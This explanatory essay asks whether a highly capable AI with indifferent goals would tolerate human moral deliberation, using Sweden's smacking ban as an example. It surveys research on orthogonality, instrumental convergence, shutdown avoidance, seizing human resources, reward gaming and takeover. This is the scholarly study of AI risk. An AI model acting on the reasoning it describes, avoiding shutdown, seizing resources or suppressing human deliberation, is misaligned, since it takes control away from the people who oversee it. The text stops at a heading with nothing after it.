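# Would a capable AI with indifferent goals tolerate human moral practice?

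## What is the argument that an AI would put a stop to human moral deliberation?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Most writing about its dangers concerns whether it would kill people or take control of the world from them. A narrower question is whether people, if they survived, could go on arguing about right and wrong, and changing their habits and laws as a result, alongside an AI that had the power to stop them. A capable AI, one able to plan and act in the world at least as well as the best people, might be able to interfere even if it were not superintelligent.

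An AI has indifferent goals if its final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake, give human welfare and human morality no weight, for or against. The standard example is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. According to the waste argument, such an AI would end human moral deliberation because the effort people spend on it doesn't advance the AI's goals.

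### Moral practice: a Swedish example

Human moral practice includes deliberating about right and wrong, criticising one another, holding each other responsible, revising values, and acting on the result through custom, law and institutions. The history of smacking in Sweden includes all of these activities. The Library of Congress recounts in *40 Years of Prohibition on Disciplinary Corporal Punishment of Children in Sweden* (2019) that the Penal Act of 1864 required parents to beat a child under 15 who had committed a crime. The same act exempted from liability a household head who used force to discipline his wife, children or farm workers.

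Such private doubt rarely leaves a record, but *Never Violence* (Modig, 2009), a booklet from Save the Children Sweden and the Swedish government, retells one case. The children's author Astrid Lindgren heard it from an old woman and told it in a prize speech in 1978. As a young mother, the woman believed that children needed smacking, and one day she sent her son into the woods to fetch a birch rod. He came back crying with a stone and told her she could throw it at him instead. She realized what he must have thought of her, put the stone on a kitchen shelf and never hit him.

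The public argument took decades. From the 1930s on, campaigners held lectures and parents' meetings, and newspapers and radio covered the subject. In 1945 members of parliament said they worried about how schools would keep order without smacking, and parliament banned it in schools in 1958. In 1966 parliament removed parents' right to smack from the family code, but many parents still believed they had it. The explicit ban passed in March 1979 by 259 votes to 6. Opponents then petitioned the European human rights bodies, without success, and the government sent a brochure to every household with children and printed the message on milk cartons. In 2003 and 2017 the Supreme Court was still working out how serious an offence a single beating was. According to Modig's booklet, adults smacked slightly over 90 percent of preschool children in 1960 and about 10 percent by 2009. Attitudes had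 changed before the law did, so the ban cannot explain the whole decline.

All of this took up lecture halls, newsprint, parliamentary time and many people's evenings, and it had no fixed end point. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018), a paper on computers in morally loaded settings, describes ethics as "a work in progress", in which the answers to how we should live keep changing as people learn to live together. On this view, an AI could stop the practice without making anyone behave worse. For example, it could freeze Swedish family law as it stood in 1864 or in 1979, and in either case Swedes would lose the ability to revise it.

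### The waste argument, premise by premise

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI's goals give human morality no weight.
2. Moral deliberation uses time and resources.
3. The AI could redirect that time and those resources to its own goals.
4. Redirecting them would gain the AI more than it would cost.
5. So the AI would redirect them, and moral deliberation would stop.

The Swedish case is enough to establish premise 2. Premise 3 depends on the AI having close to full control, so that no person, state or other AI can stop or seriously hinder it. The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that the AI acts on every net gain, however small. An AI that stopped looking for gains once its results were good enough might never interfere with people's evening meetings.

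The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which the first three premises do not support. By hypothesis, morality counts for nothing in the AI's goals. It doesn't follow that the AI has no reason to let morality use up resources, and indifference gives it no reason to stop the practice either. Similarly, a farmer who doesn't care about birdsong has no reason to silence the birds unless he has a better use for what they take, and that use is worth the trouble of getting rid of them.

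The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a closely related argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He describes a future, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", in which activities that people enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, love, art, parenting and philosophy, become rare or vanish. These activities helped our ancestors survive, or at least did not hurt them much, but in a later economy the fittest agents might be those that do only drab, repetitive work. Bostrom offers this scenario as a reason to doubt that evolution will keep leading to good outcomes, not as a prediction.

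Bostrom's mechanism, unlike that of the waste argument, is competition. Agents who spend time on philosophy lose ground to agents who do not, even if nobody has concluded that philosophy is a waste or decided to suppress it. A single AI in full control has no rivals, so it would not face this pressure and would need a reason of its own to suppress philosophy. Bostrom also distinguishes two ways of losing such a competition. The losers may run out of resources and die out, or they may keep their numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. If human moral practice lost only in the second way, it could continue much as before, as a small part of a far larger economy.

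### What could happen to the practice, and why

Waste is one possible motive among several, and an end to moral deliberation is one possible result. There are four outcomes worth keeping apart:

- **Destruction.** The AI kills people or takes away what they need to live, and the practice goes with them.
- **Suppression.** People go on living, but the AI stops or disables the practice.
- **Toleration without influence.** People deliberate freely, and nothing of importance depends on what they conclude.
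- **Toleration with influence.** People deliberate freely, and their conclusions still shape at least part of the world.

Toleration here means leaving the practice alone despite being able to stop it, and requires no approval or support. Philosophers often require more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* reserves the word for cases where the tolerant party thinks the practice is wrong or bad but has reasons to put up with it, and classes cases without that objection as indifference. By that standard, an indifferent AI could not tolerate anything. But the entry's "permission conception" comes very close to the AI's position. Under this conception, an authority lets a minority live by its own beliefs as long as the minority accepts its subordinate place, as in the entry's example of the Edict of Nantes of 1598. One reason to do so is that leaving the minority alone is less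 burdensome than any alternative, and an authority can act for that reason without caring about the minority at all.

The two kinds of toleration differ in what happens after people have made up their minds. Suppose the Swedish parliament had voted 259 to 6 and the AI that ran the schools, the police and the courts had carried on as before. Nobody would have been silenced, but the vote would have had no effect. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for superintelligence, predicts that human preferences would stop mattering in roughly this way, even if the system were not hostile, because people would no longer have the power to enforce them.

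Most of this literature agrees that the AI would not be acting out of hostility. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) illustrates this with the way people treat other species. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon, not because they want to enslave pigs, and hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without setting out to exterminate it. The pigs' treatment is something like suppression rather than destruction, since they stay alive but can do little of what pigs do. In both cases, though, people wanted something from the animals' bodies. Neither example shows people interfering with animals merely because the animals were spending their time on something useless to us, which is what the waste argument requires.

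An AI might act against moral practice from any of three motives. First, it might consider deliberation a waste of the time and materials that go into it. An AI with only this motive would have no reason to interfere if it had no other use for the participants. Second, it might need the land, energy and matter on which people live, however they spend their time. This motive draws on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to find the same means useful. Of the three motives, this one leads most directly to destruction, though an AI acting on it would have no particular interest in morality. Third, it might fear opposition, because people who talk freely may decide to switch it off. ("Fear" here means a calculation of risk, and the AI need not feel anything.) This motive could lead it to suppress moral practice even if the practice used no resources.

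### Could a superintelligence stay indifferent?

Premise 1 needs its own defence, because many people's first thought is that a mind much better than ours at reasoning would also reason better about ethics and act accordingly. The philosopher Leonard Dung rejects that conclusion, but he acknowledges the intuition's appeal in his summary of *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, citing the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Werner Heisenberg is the notable exception. The remark is weak evidence, because the scientists were human beings with a human upbringing, and many of them belonged to the groups the regime was persecuting.

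The standard answer is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's 2012 name for the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at reaching goals, whatever they are. Improving a chess program makes it better at winning chess games without giving it a different aim.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for that kind of intelligence, which they call instrumental, but deny that it covers general intelligence, the kind people have. A generally intelligent agent can step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. An adult playing chess against a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon argue that an AI must be able to step back in this way to endanger humanity, because a program that can think only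 about chess is no threat. They imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. On the usual account, this system can work out that it will not win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it never thinks that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider it arbitrary to suppose that the system could have the first two thoughts but not the others.

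The mathematician Olle Häggström answered within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). His central point is that calling a thought "open" to the AI is ambiguous, because it could mean that the AI can consider the thought or that it would accept it. A superintelligence could certainly consider whether keeping promises is better than breaking them, but it might not accept that it is. Intelligence can make some ideas harder to accept; a cleverer agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then the claim about promises is false, other things being equal, and the AI will correctly reject it.

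The same reasoning applies to changing goals. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximiser to consider whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It can judge the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce, and keeping the old goal will almost always produce more. Dung compares this to a football player who wants his team to win and so has reason to avoid coming to support the other side. In one exception, described by Häggström, a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser converts to ecosystem preservation, and promises a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it complies. The maximiser would then rewrite its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

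This refutes the idea that the ability to reflect would by itself make an AI moral. It is less helpful in explaining why people, who also reflect, so often change their goals. Häggström suggests that people are confused about their final goals, if they have any, and that a superintelligence would not be. That may be true, but it assumes that the AI has a single, precise and stable goal from the start, which a real system might not have.

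Petersen (2016) argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* that even the goal "maximise paperclips" leaves a great deal open. It doesn't settle whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long that are too small to hold any paper, or clips in a world with no paper and no people left to use them. Designers cannot answer all such questions in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its final goal is, and Petersen takes learning a final goal to be a way of reasoning about it. The AI would look for the reading that best fits its other beliefs and aims, and he thinks ethics can enter into that reasoning. He grants that it is highly controversial whether coherence alone is enough for ethics, and cites Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who seeks as much suffering as possible. A paperclip maximiser could presumably decide whether staples count without coming to care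 about people.

Häggström concedes that most of his reasoning would fail if three claims in moral philosophy were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and an agent that learns them must act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and doubts that it holds. He also admits that his argument is slightly circular, since it assumes that stable final goals such as making paperclips are possible, and the combination would rule them out.

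Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) examines the claim about motivation, which philosophers call moral internalism. In its strong form, it holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 41 percent of the specialists in this area accepted or leaned towards internalism, against 45 percent for externalism, and 65 percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Internalists and realists overlap less than these figures might suggest, because realists are more likely to be externalists. Many internalists hold only a weaker version, in which moral judgments necessarily motivate only agents who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

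Dung grants strong internalism for the sake of argument and finds that it still gives no protection. Amoralists understand ethics very well, perhaps well enough to teach it, but feel no pull to act on it. Strong internalists accept that people can talk and reason this way, but deny that they are making genuine moral judgements. Likewise, if a machine declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies that its declaration was not a sincere moral judgement, but does not make the killing any less possible. "This is not comforting", Dung remarks. *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the gap between knowing and caring with people who learn evolutionary biology but do not go on to spend their lives donating to sperm and egg banks.

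Dung's reply seems right, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement and can't be used to predict how a machine will behave. But this reply is mostly a negative argument, and his positive evidence is more tentative. In reinforcement learning, a standard way of training AI systems, designers choose a reward and the system becomes good at collecting it, almost regardless of what the reward is. Programs trained on video games have learned to circle endlessly for points instead of playing the game as intended. As Dung notes, it is an open question whether training on nearly any reward could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

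So indifferent goals are possible, as far as anyone has shown. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers on AI risk for treating this possibility as if it showed that such goals are likely. The waste argument assumes indifference, so it doesn't need to estimate how likely indifference is. Moral practice would not be safe even if we assumed that the AI cared about morality. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) points out that people have no agreed moral code for an AI to adopt, and that an AI which always treated reasoning beings as ends would be bound not to lie to people or kill them but need not care whether they flourish. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* goes further, suggesting that an AI bent on moral perfection might deprive people of the chance to live ethical lives of their own.

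### Two choices and one comparison

If an indifferent AI has full control, the argument depends entirely on premise 4, which is a comparison of gains and losses. The AI would make that comparison twice, first to decide whether to let people keep the resources they live on and then, if it does, whether to let them go on deliberating.

Take people's survival first. On one side stand the reasons to leave them alone: the value of their cooperation to the AI, any weight the AI gives them or that something induces it to give them, and the cost of removing them. On the other side stand the resources the AI forgoes by leaving them where they are, and the loss it can expect from their opposition. In letters, the AI leaves people alone if

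V + K + C > R + D.

The choice about deliberation has the same form, but each term now counts only what the practice itself adds. Small letters mark the difference.

| Term | Whether people keep what they live on | Whether living people may go on deliberating |
|---|---|---|
| V, v | Value of people's cooperation | Extra value of cooperation from people who are free to deliberate |
| K, k | Weight the AI gives people, or is induced to give them | Weight on their freedom to deliberate |
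| C, c | Cost of removing people | Cost of stopping the practice while people live on |
| R, r | Resources forgone by leaving people in place | Time and materials the AI could recover from deliberation |
| D, d | Expected loss from people's opposition | The part of that loss that comes from deliberation |

If an AI's goals are strictly indifferent, K and k are zero unless something outside those goals, such as a bargain, leads it to act as if people mattered. If the AI has slight concern, meaning it cares just enough about people's survival or freedom to give up a tiny share of its resources, one or both are positive. The waste argument includes only r, setting v and k to zero and omitting c, so its conclusion follows only if stopping people from deliberating takes almost no resources or the hours it frees are worth a lot to the AI.

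An AI that leaves people alone while it depends on them could also reconsider once it no longer needs them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar risk among groups of roughly equal power that tolerate each other to avoid conflict, as at Augsburg in 1555. If the balance of power shifts, the stronger group may no longer see a reason to hold back.

An argument about people's survival does not settle whether an AI would tolerate their moral practice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that V is 6, K is 0 and C is 5, while R is 8 and D is 2. The first three add up to 11 and the last two to 10, so the AI leaves people what they live on. Now suppose that by stopping deliberation the AI would lose 1 and avoid 1.5 in expected opposition, with the other small terms at zero. It would then let people survive but suppress the practice. If it would lose 2 instead, it would tolerate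 the practice, even though the totals for survival are the same.

The two choices can also affect each other. If D rises to 4, leaving people entirely alone is no longer worthwhile for the AI, at 11 against 12. But suppose 3 of those 4 units come from what people decide when they deliberate, and preventing this takes 1 unit. Keeping people alive but stopping their deliberation is then better for the AI than removing them, at 11 against 10, so the AI has reason to let them live only if it suppresses their deliberation.

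## Would indifference to people lead an AI to take what they need?

An AI that is indifferent to people might still have a use for the land they live on. Instrumental convergence is the usual explanation of why almost any AI would. It is also the main reason to expect R, the resources an AI gives up by leaving people in place, to matter much in its choice.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI with harmless goals could still be harmful. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would share a number of "drives", tendencies that will be there unless someone explicitly counteracts them. For example, an AI might always do whatever it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. It would protect itself if it predicted that its destruction would mean fewer paperclips. For the same reason, it would resist changes to its goal and gather resources.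 It could do all this without valuing survival or wealth for their own sake.

Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis in 2012. In wording quoted by Thorstad (2026) in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he calls some instrumental values convergent because attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations, so they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He lists five: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Bostrom argues that even an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi might have reason to remove people, in a passage that the philosopher Gallow quotes in *Instrumental Convergence?*: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

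### The region where people live

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model of the claim about resources. Their universe consists of n regions. Each region is in some state, and at each time step the AI takes an action in each region, which may change its state. The AI also has a stock of resources that it divides among the regions, and what it puts into a region determines which actions it can take there. Some actions use up resources and others yield new ones. A resource can be anything that makes more actions possible, so machines and techniques count as well as energy and matter. The AI values the final state of each region separately and adds up the results:

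U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

It then carries out whichever plan gives the highest total.

Suppose people live in region h, and let U_h be the amount h adds to the AI's total utility. The AI is indifferent to h if U_h is the same whether h contains a city, a forest, bare rock or anything else. The AI then acts in h only as a means to something elsewhere.

The result uses two definitions. A null action is one that yields no new resources. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions that may need resources to start, but yields new ones along the way without permanently using any up. Solar panels are the standard example, because they take energy to make and later produce enough to replace it.

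The first theorem shows only that if there is a cheap lunch in h that needs only resources the AI would otherwise leave idle, at least one of the AI's best plans takes resources from h. A plan that leaves h alone might be equally good. The second theorem gives a condition under which every best plan takes something from h. Let u be the best total the AI can reach in the other regions without anything from h. If a cheap lunch in h would make possible a plan worth more than u, then all of the AI's best plans take something from h. This follows because region h adds the same constant to the total under every plan, so a plan that takes nothing from h reaches at most u plus that constant, and the plan that draws on h exceeds it.

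Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy "Bit Universe", in which regions are strings of 0s and 1s. The AI can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and it can use one unit of energy to flip a bit. Suppose the human region h starts as 1, 0, 1 and region a starts as 0, 0, 0. The AI scores 1 for each bit in region a that ends up as a 1, and nothing in h affects its score. If it leaves h alone, it has to burn one bit of region a to flip another, and it finishes with 1. If it burns all three bits of h, it can flip all three bits of region a and finish with 3. More generally, as long as the other regions contain at least as many 0s as h has bits, an indifferent AI burns every bit in h, or all but one.

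The third theorem covers an AI that is not quite indifferent. If it values each 1 in h at 0.1, the state of h can change its total by at most 0.3. Leaving h alone would give it 1 from region a and at most 0.3 from h, well short of 3, so it burns h anyway. A weight of 2 would stop it burning the 1s in h, but the AI would also turn the 0 into a 1, because it values 1s rather than whatever pattern the inhabitants prefer. Valuing people's freedom to arrange their region as they like would be a different kind of concern, which the Bit Universe does not include.

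These theorems depend on a good many assumptions. The AI finds the best plan there is, which in practice would take something close to omniscience. Only the final state matters to it, so it is never in a hurry. The regions affect one another only through the AI's own stock of resources, so the inhabitants of h cannot interfere with its projects elsewhere. The AI stands outside the universe it acts on, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they can represent its destruction only crudely. Most importantly for an argument about indifference, the second theorem applies only if more resources would make possible a better result. An AI that wanted exactly a hundred paperclips, and already had them, could be as indifferent to people as any paperclip maximiser without meeting this condition. (Outside the model, it might still want resources to make sure that nobody took its paperclips away.)

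The second theorem guarantees only that the AI takes something. Taking one solar panel from a roof in Uppsala would satisfy it. To conclude that the AI strips the whole region, one has to repeat the argument for each further item, and it holds only while that item is worth more to the AI than what it gives up to get it. *New paper* (2015), the announcement of the work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares directed, includes the same proviso.

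The proviso also explains why abundance elsewhere would not protect people. Frank Tipler had argued that resources are so plentiful that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an AI with access to the asteroid belt could take both the belt and the Earth. It would spare the Earth only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded, which they consider implausible for a biosphere so rich in energy. In the notation of the earlier comparison, their AI weighs R against C, and the third theorem adds K. The value of people's cooperation, V, matters only where trade is the most efficient way to get their resources, and the expected loss from their opposition, D, is not counted separately.

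### Two rooms and an off switch

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied control rather than resources. They used a standard model from reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much less later rewards count. If γ is 1/2, each step of delay halves a reward's value.

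In their example, slightly simplified, an AI stands in a corridor and can go left, go right or shut down. The room on the right has two positions, and the AI can stay in either or move between them. The room on the left also has two positions, but the AI can't stay in one of them and has to step out and come back. Shutdown is a single state that the AI can't leave. Once the AI leaves the corridor, it can't return.

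Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state s, they take the best discounted total reward the AI could collect starting from there, V*(s), subtract the reward of s itself, since the AI has no control over where it already is, and average the result over possible reward functions R:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

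The factor in front turns the total into a reward per step. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An AI in shutdown gets the reward for that state, which is 1/2 on average. An AI in the room on the right can settle in the better of two positions, and the larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3. In the room on the left, starting from the position where the AI can stay and with γ at 1/2, the average is about 0.61. It is lower than 2/3 because, if the better position is the one where the AI can't stay, it can collect that reward only every other step.

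These averages depend on how one draws the rewards. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't, so they counted rearrangements of the rewards. For a patient AI, if we leave out the room on the left, there are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 1 and 0 to shutdown and the two positions on the right. In two of them, shutdown gets the 3 and the AI does best to switch itself off. In the other four, it does best to go right. "Most reward functions" means that, whatever rewards one starts with, at least as many ways of distributing them among the states favour the side with more options as favour the side with fewer. The theorem requires that the larger set of options contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one, and that the AI have no other way to reach either.

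Such models usually represent shutdown as a state with no exit, so the best policy for most reward functions avoids it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted AIs would also accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but they do not prove this. They leave to later work whether real AIs, which learn their behaviour through training and do not compute perfect policies, would act in the same way.

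### Would the AI go after what is useful?

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but objects to how people use it. In his view, Bostrom's sentence combines two claims. The first, Goal Realization, is that some things, such as money or power, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Even Goal Pursuit does not show that AI threatens humanity's future. That would require Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue such things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

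Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of other people. Most of us pursue money to some extent, but few of us rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity.

This argument is persuasive about AI in general, but much weaker when applied to an AI with indifferent goals. Thorstad leaves the money where it is because of the other things he cares about. Without those, his only reasons would be the effort and the lack of anything to spend the money on, since the example rules out arrest. An indifferent AI could still have values that happened to protect people, though its indifference gives no reason to expect this. If it wanted to preserve old-growth forest, for instance, people who lived in the forest might benefit.

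Thorstad also doubts that anyone would build an AI with such goals. Slight misalignment is easy to imagine, and he gives the example of a system that values people drinking green tea a little too much. Disempowerment requires something closer to what he calls catastrophic underweighting, in which an AI treats people's loss of control as far less bad than it is. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, and gave the right moral reasons. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a powerful system would act, but it does show that a crude instruction need not produce a crude understanding of it. However, Thorstad's argument concerns how often indifferent AIs would occur.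 An AI with indifferent goals would be the extreme case of catastrophic underweighting, since it would not treat people's loss of control as bad at all.

Thorstad then makes three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues, one of which he calls premise shifting. The theorem concerns AIs that avoid being shut down, whereas the argument for catastrophe requires AIs that set out to disempower people. Avoiding shutdown would help explain why people could not stop an AI from disempowering them, but not why it would try to. Power in this technical sense is also compatible with benevolence, since an AI that wanted to help humanity or save the whales would prefer to be in a good position to do so.

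The model of regions is the best reply to this objection, because its theorems are about taking resources rather than avoiding shutdown. (Thorstad argues against that model too, in a longer version of his paper.) Assuming indifference rules out the AI that wants to help humanity, but not the one that wants to save the whales, which might want the oceans, the fishing fleets and the ports, or only a ban on whaling. Thorstad also points out, following Gallow, that disempowering people might close off some of an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. That objection still stands, but its strength depends on whether people have anything to offer an AI.

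Thorstad's objection from "threat durability" is more ingenious. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. The AI can move between any two of them in a single step, but it can never leave the network. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains more options than either room, so by the theorem's own reasoning, most reward functions make it best to go in and stay there. Then either designers could easily remove the threat by telling AIs about Dreamland, or a sophisticated AI would realise that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and not be tempted. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what the AI will do, so the original argument about shutdown also fails.

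The best reply is to consider the AI's goal instead of counting states. A paperclip maximiser would stay out of Dreamland, however many states it contains, because there are no paperclips there. This is convincing if the AI wants something in the outside world, but indifference to people does not guarantee that. An AI that wanted only to count sheep in its own memory would be indifferent to people and might go into Dreamland. It would leave people alone if the computers it already had were enough. If it wanted to count as many sheep as possible, it would want more computers, and people would be no safer from it than from the paperclip maximiser.

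The last of the three, which Thorstad calls the motivational inertness of involution, is about rearranging rewards. An involution is a rearrangement that swaps pairs of states and leaves the rest alone. Suppose an AI values shutdown at 3 and no other state above 2. It will shut itself down. Most rearrangements of its values would produce an AI that does not, but the original AI still acts on the values it has. The thought may be that it was lucky to get those values. Thorstad replies with the example of an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, most rearrangements of these numbers favour a crime, but this does not make him any more likely to have grown up a criminal, because neither upbringing nor training picks values at random.

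This seems to be his best objection to using the theorem as a forecast. It is much weaker here, because the waste argument assumes the AI already has indifferent goals, so nobody needs to show that it could easily have acquired them. The objection is still a reason not to use the theorem to fill in the rest of the AI's goals. Most rearrangements of a reward function may favour keeping options open, but it does not follow that an indifferent AI's particular goals would require much land.

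### What if its desires were random?

Gallow tests the thesis in a case that ought to favour it. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He does not expect Sia to prefer any possible world to any other, and learning how much Sia values one outcome would give him no information about how much it values the rest. He then asks what Sia would do if it were perfectly rational.

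In a one-off decision between two options, Sia is just as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one is to turn humanity into computers and the other is to leave it alone. With three options that lead to different outcomes, Sia has at least a 25 percent chance of picking any given one, and with four options, at least a 12.5 percent chance.

Gallow does find that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to choose acts that give it more choices later. To illustrate the last of these biases, suppose Sia can commit to a plan for taking one of ten prizes, with one offered today and one on each of the next nine days. Nine of the ten plans begin with waiting, and Sia is as likely to want one prize as another, so it waits on the first day nine times out of ten. Gallow denies that these biases lead to the other goals on Bostrom's list.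 A highly disruptive agent might leave less to chance by ending its own life than by protecting it. Sia could leave more to chance by improving its own mind, because it would not know what it would choose afterwards.

An AI that is indifferent to people is no longer equally likely to take what they need or leave it. Gallow's random draw includes desires for people to flourish and desires for them to vanish, which cancel out on average. Assuming indifference removes both kinds. The two options then differ only in how they affect the AI's other aims, and extra resources will help those aims more often than they harm them. Sia might dislike taking in itself, for example because it would rather not interrupt its calculation of pi, but without information about Sia's tastes, we have no reason to think it more likely to dislike taking than to like it. Gallow's one-off decisions also leave out the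 usual reason for gathering resources, which is to use them later.

Gallow's examples of useful things that aren't worth pursuing still hold. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become one, because the time it would take is worth more to him than the money and he would probably fail. If Sia wants only to bring a customer a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, collecting the customer's atoms would delay the milk. This Sia may be completely indifferent to the customer, but the model of regions can't represent it, because an AI that values only final states doesn't care how long it takes to reach them.

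Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligence could acquire resources with only minor drawbacks. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks minor assumes something about the agent's desires. He is right about distaste or impatience, but using energy and time is also a drawback, and a more capable AI needs less of both to do the same job. How much less it would need to remove or spare people depends on physics and engineering.

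### Near-absolute power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis against both philosophers. He grants that the earlier theorems assume too much about the AI's goals or its surroundings to support a claim about a wide range of goals and situations. His own version uses decision trees and assumes almost nothing about what the agent wants, except that it wants something. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it. If that position also widens the range in every direction, as all-purpose resources such as money or energy might, then almost any agent with preferences will choose it.

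Most real choices, however, open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict the choices of agents we know so little about. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is content with every outcome but one prefers the first position, because it can then be certain of a good result, while the second would give it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants only a single outcome prefers the second position, which gives that outcome a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3, so neither position is simply more powerful than the other.

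This difficulty shrinks as an agent nears absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent's goals, no position is better for it than absolute power, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. He therefore expects the thesis to be more informative about AIs with a good chance of gaining such power, unless they can already expect excellent results without it or would have to sacrifice too much to get it. In a world of many competing powers, where even the strongest cannot hope to dominate, the thesis might be of little help in predicting what AIs would do.

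The thesis predicts that an AI would try to gain full control. The waste argument assumes the AI already has it, so the thesis doesn't settle what the AI would do next. An AI with full control can bring about almost any outcome, including one in which the Swedes keep Sweden. Its choice depends on what it wants and what resources it needs for that.

One agent's power also doesn't always come at the expense of another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that each would go along with whatever anyone else suggested, which gives each of them absolute power over the toppings. This would end if they seriously disagreed, and he thinks power must be at least partly a contest where agents want different things and won't defer to each other. A paperclip maximiser might want to use the same steel differently from the owners of a steel mill, but it is harder to see why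 it would care about their opinions on smacking children.

### Could the AI drop its goal?

So far the AI's goals have stayed fixed. Bostrom includes goal preservation in his list of convergent instrumental goals, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires it. Instrumental rationality tells an agent to take the means to the goals it has. In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She gives up the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. She never turned down cake while she had the goal, so they argue that she never failed to take the means to a goal she had at the time.

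A critic in the paper's discussion thread on the forum LessWrong answers with another of the paper's examples, slightly simplified. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, the wall will not get painted. The critic argues that she makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and must keep the goal to get one. Southan and his co-authors anticipated this objection. They reply that depriving oneself of the means to a goal is normally irrational, but not when the means is having the goal, because the agent then cannot fail while still having it.

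The critic seems to be right about any AI that judges the future by its present goal, as Häggström's paperclip maximiser does when someone suggests that it protect ecosystems instead. Whether AIs would have goals of this kind is an open question. Southan claims only that giving up a goal is not irrational. He does not predict that AIs will abandon their goals, and he grants that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

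Even if he is right, an indifferent AI would have the same reason to take resources for as long as it remained indifferent. The timing problem matters more for how long people could rely on any arrangement with it. An AI that had left them alone for a century might come to want something else that required their land, or might come to care about them.

### A debate in the human region

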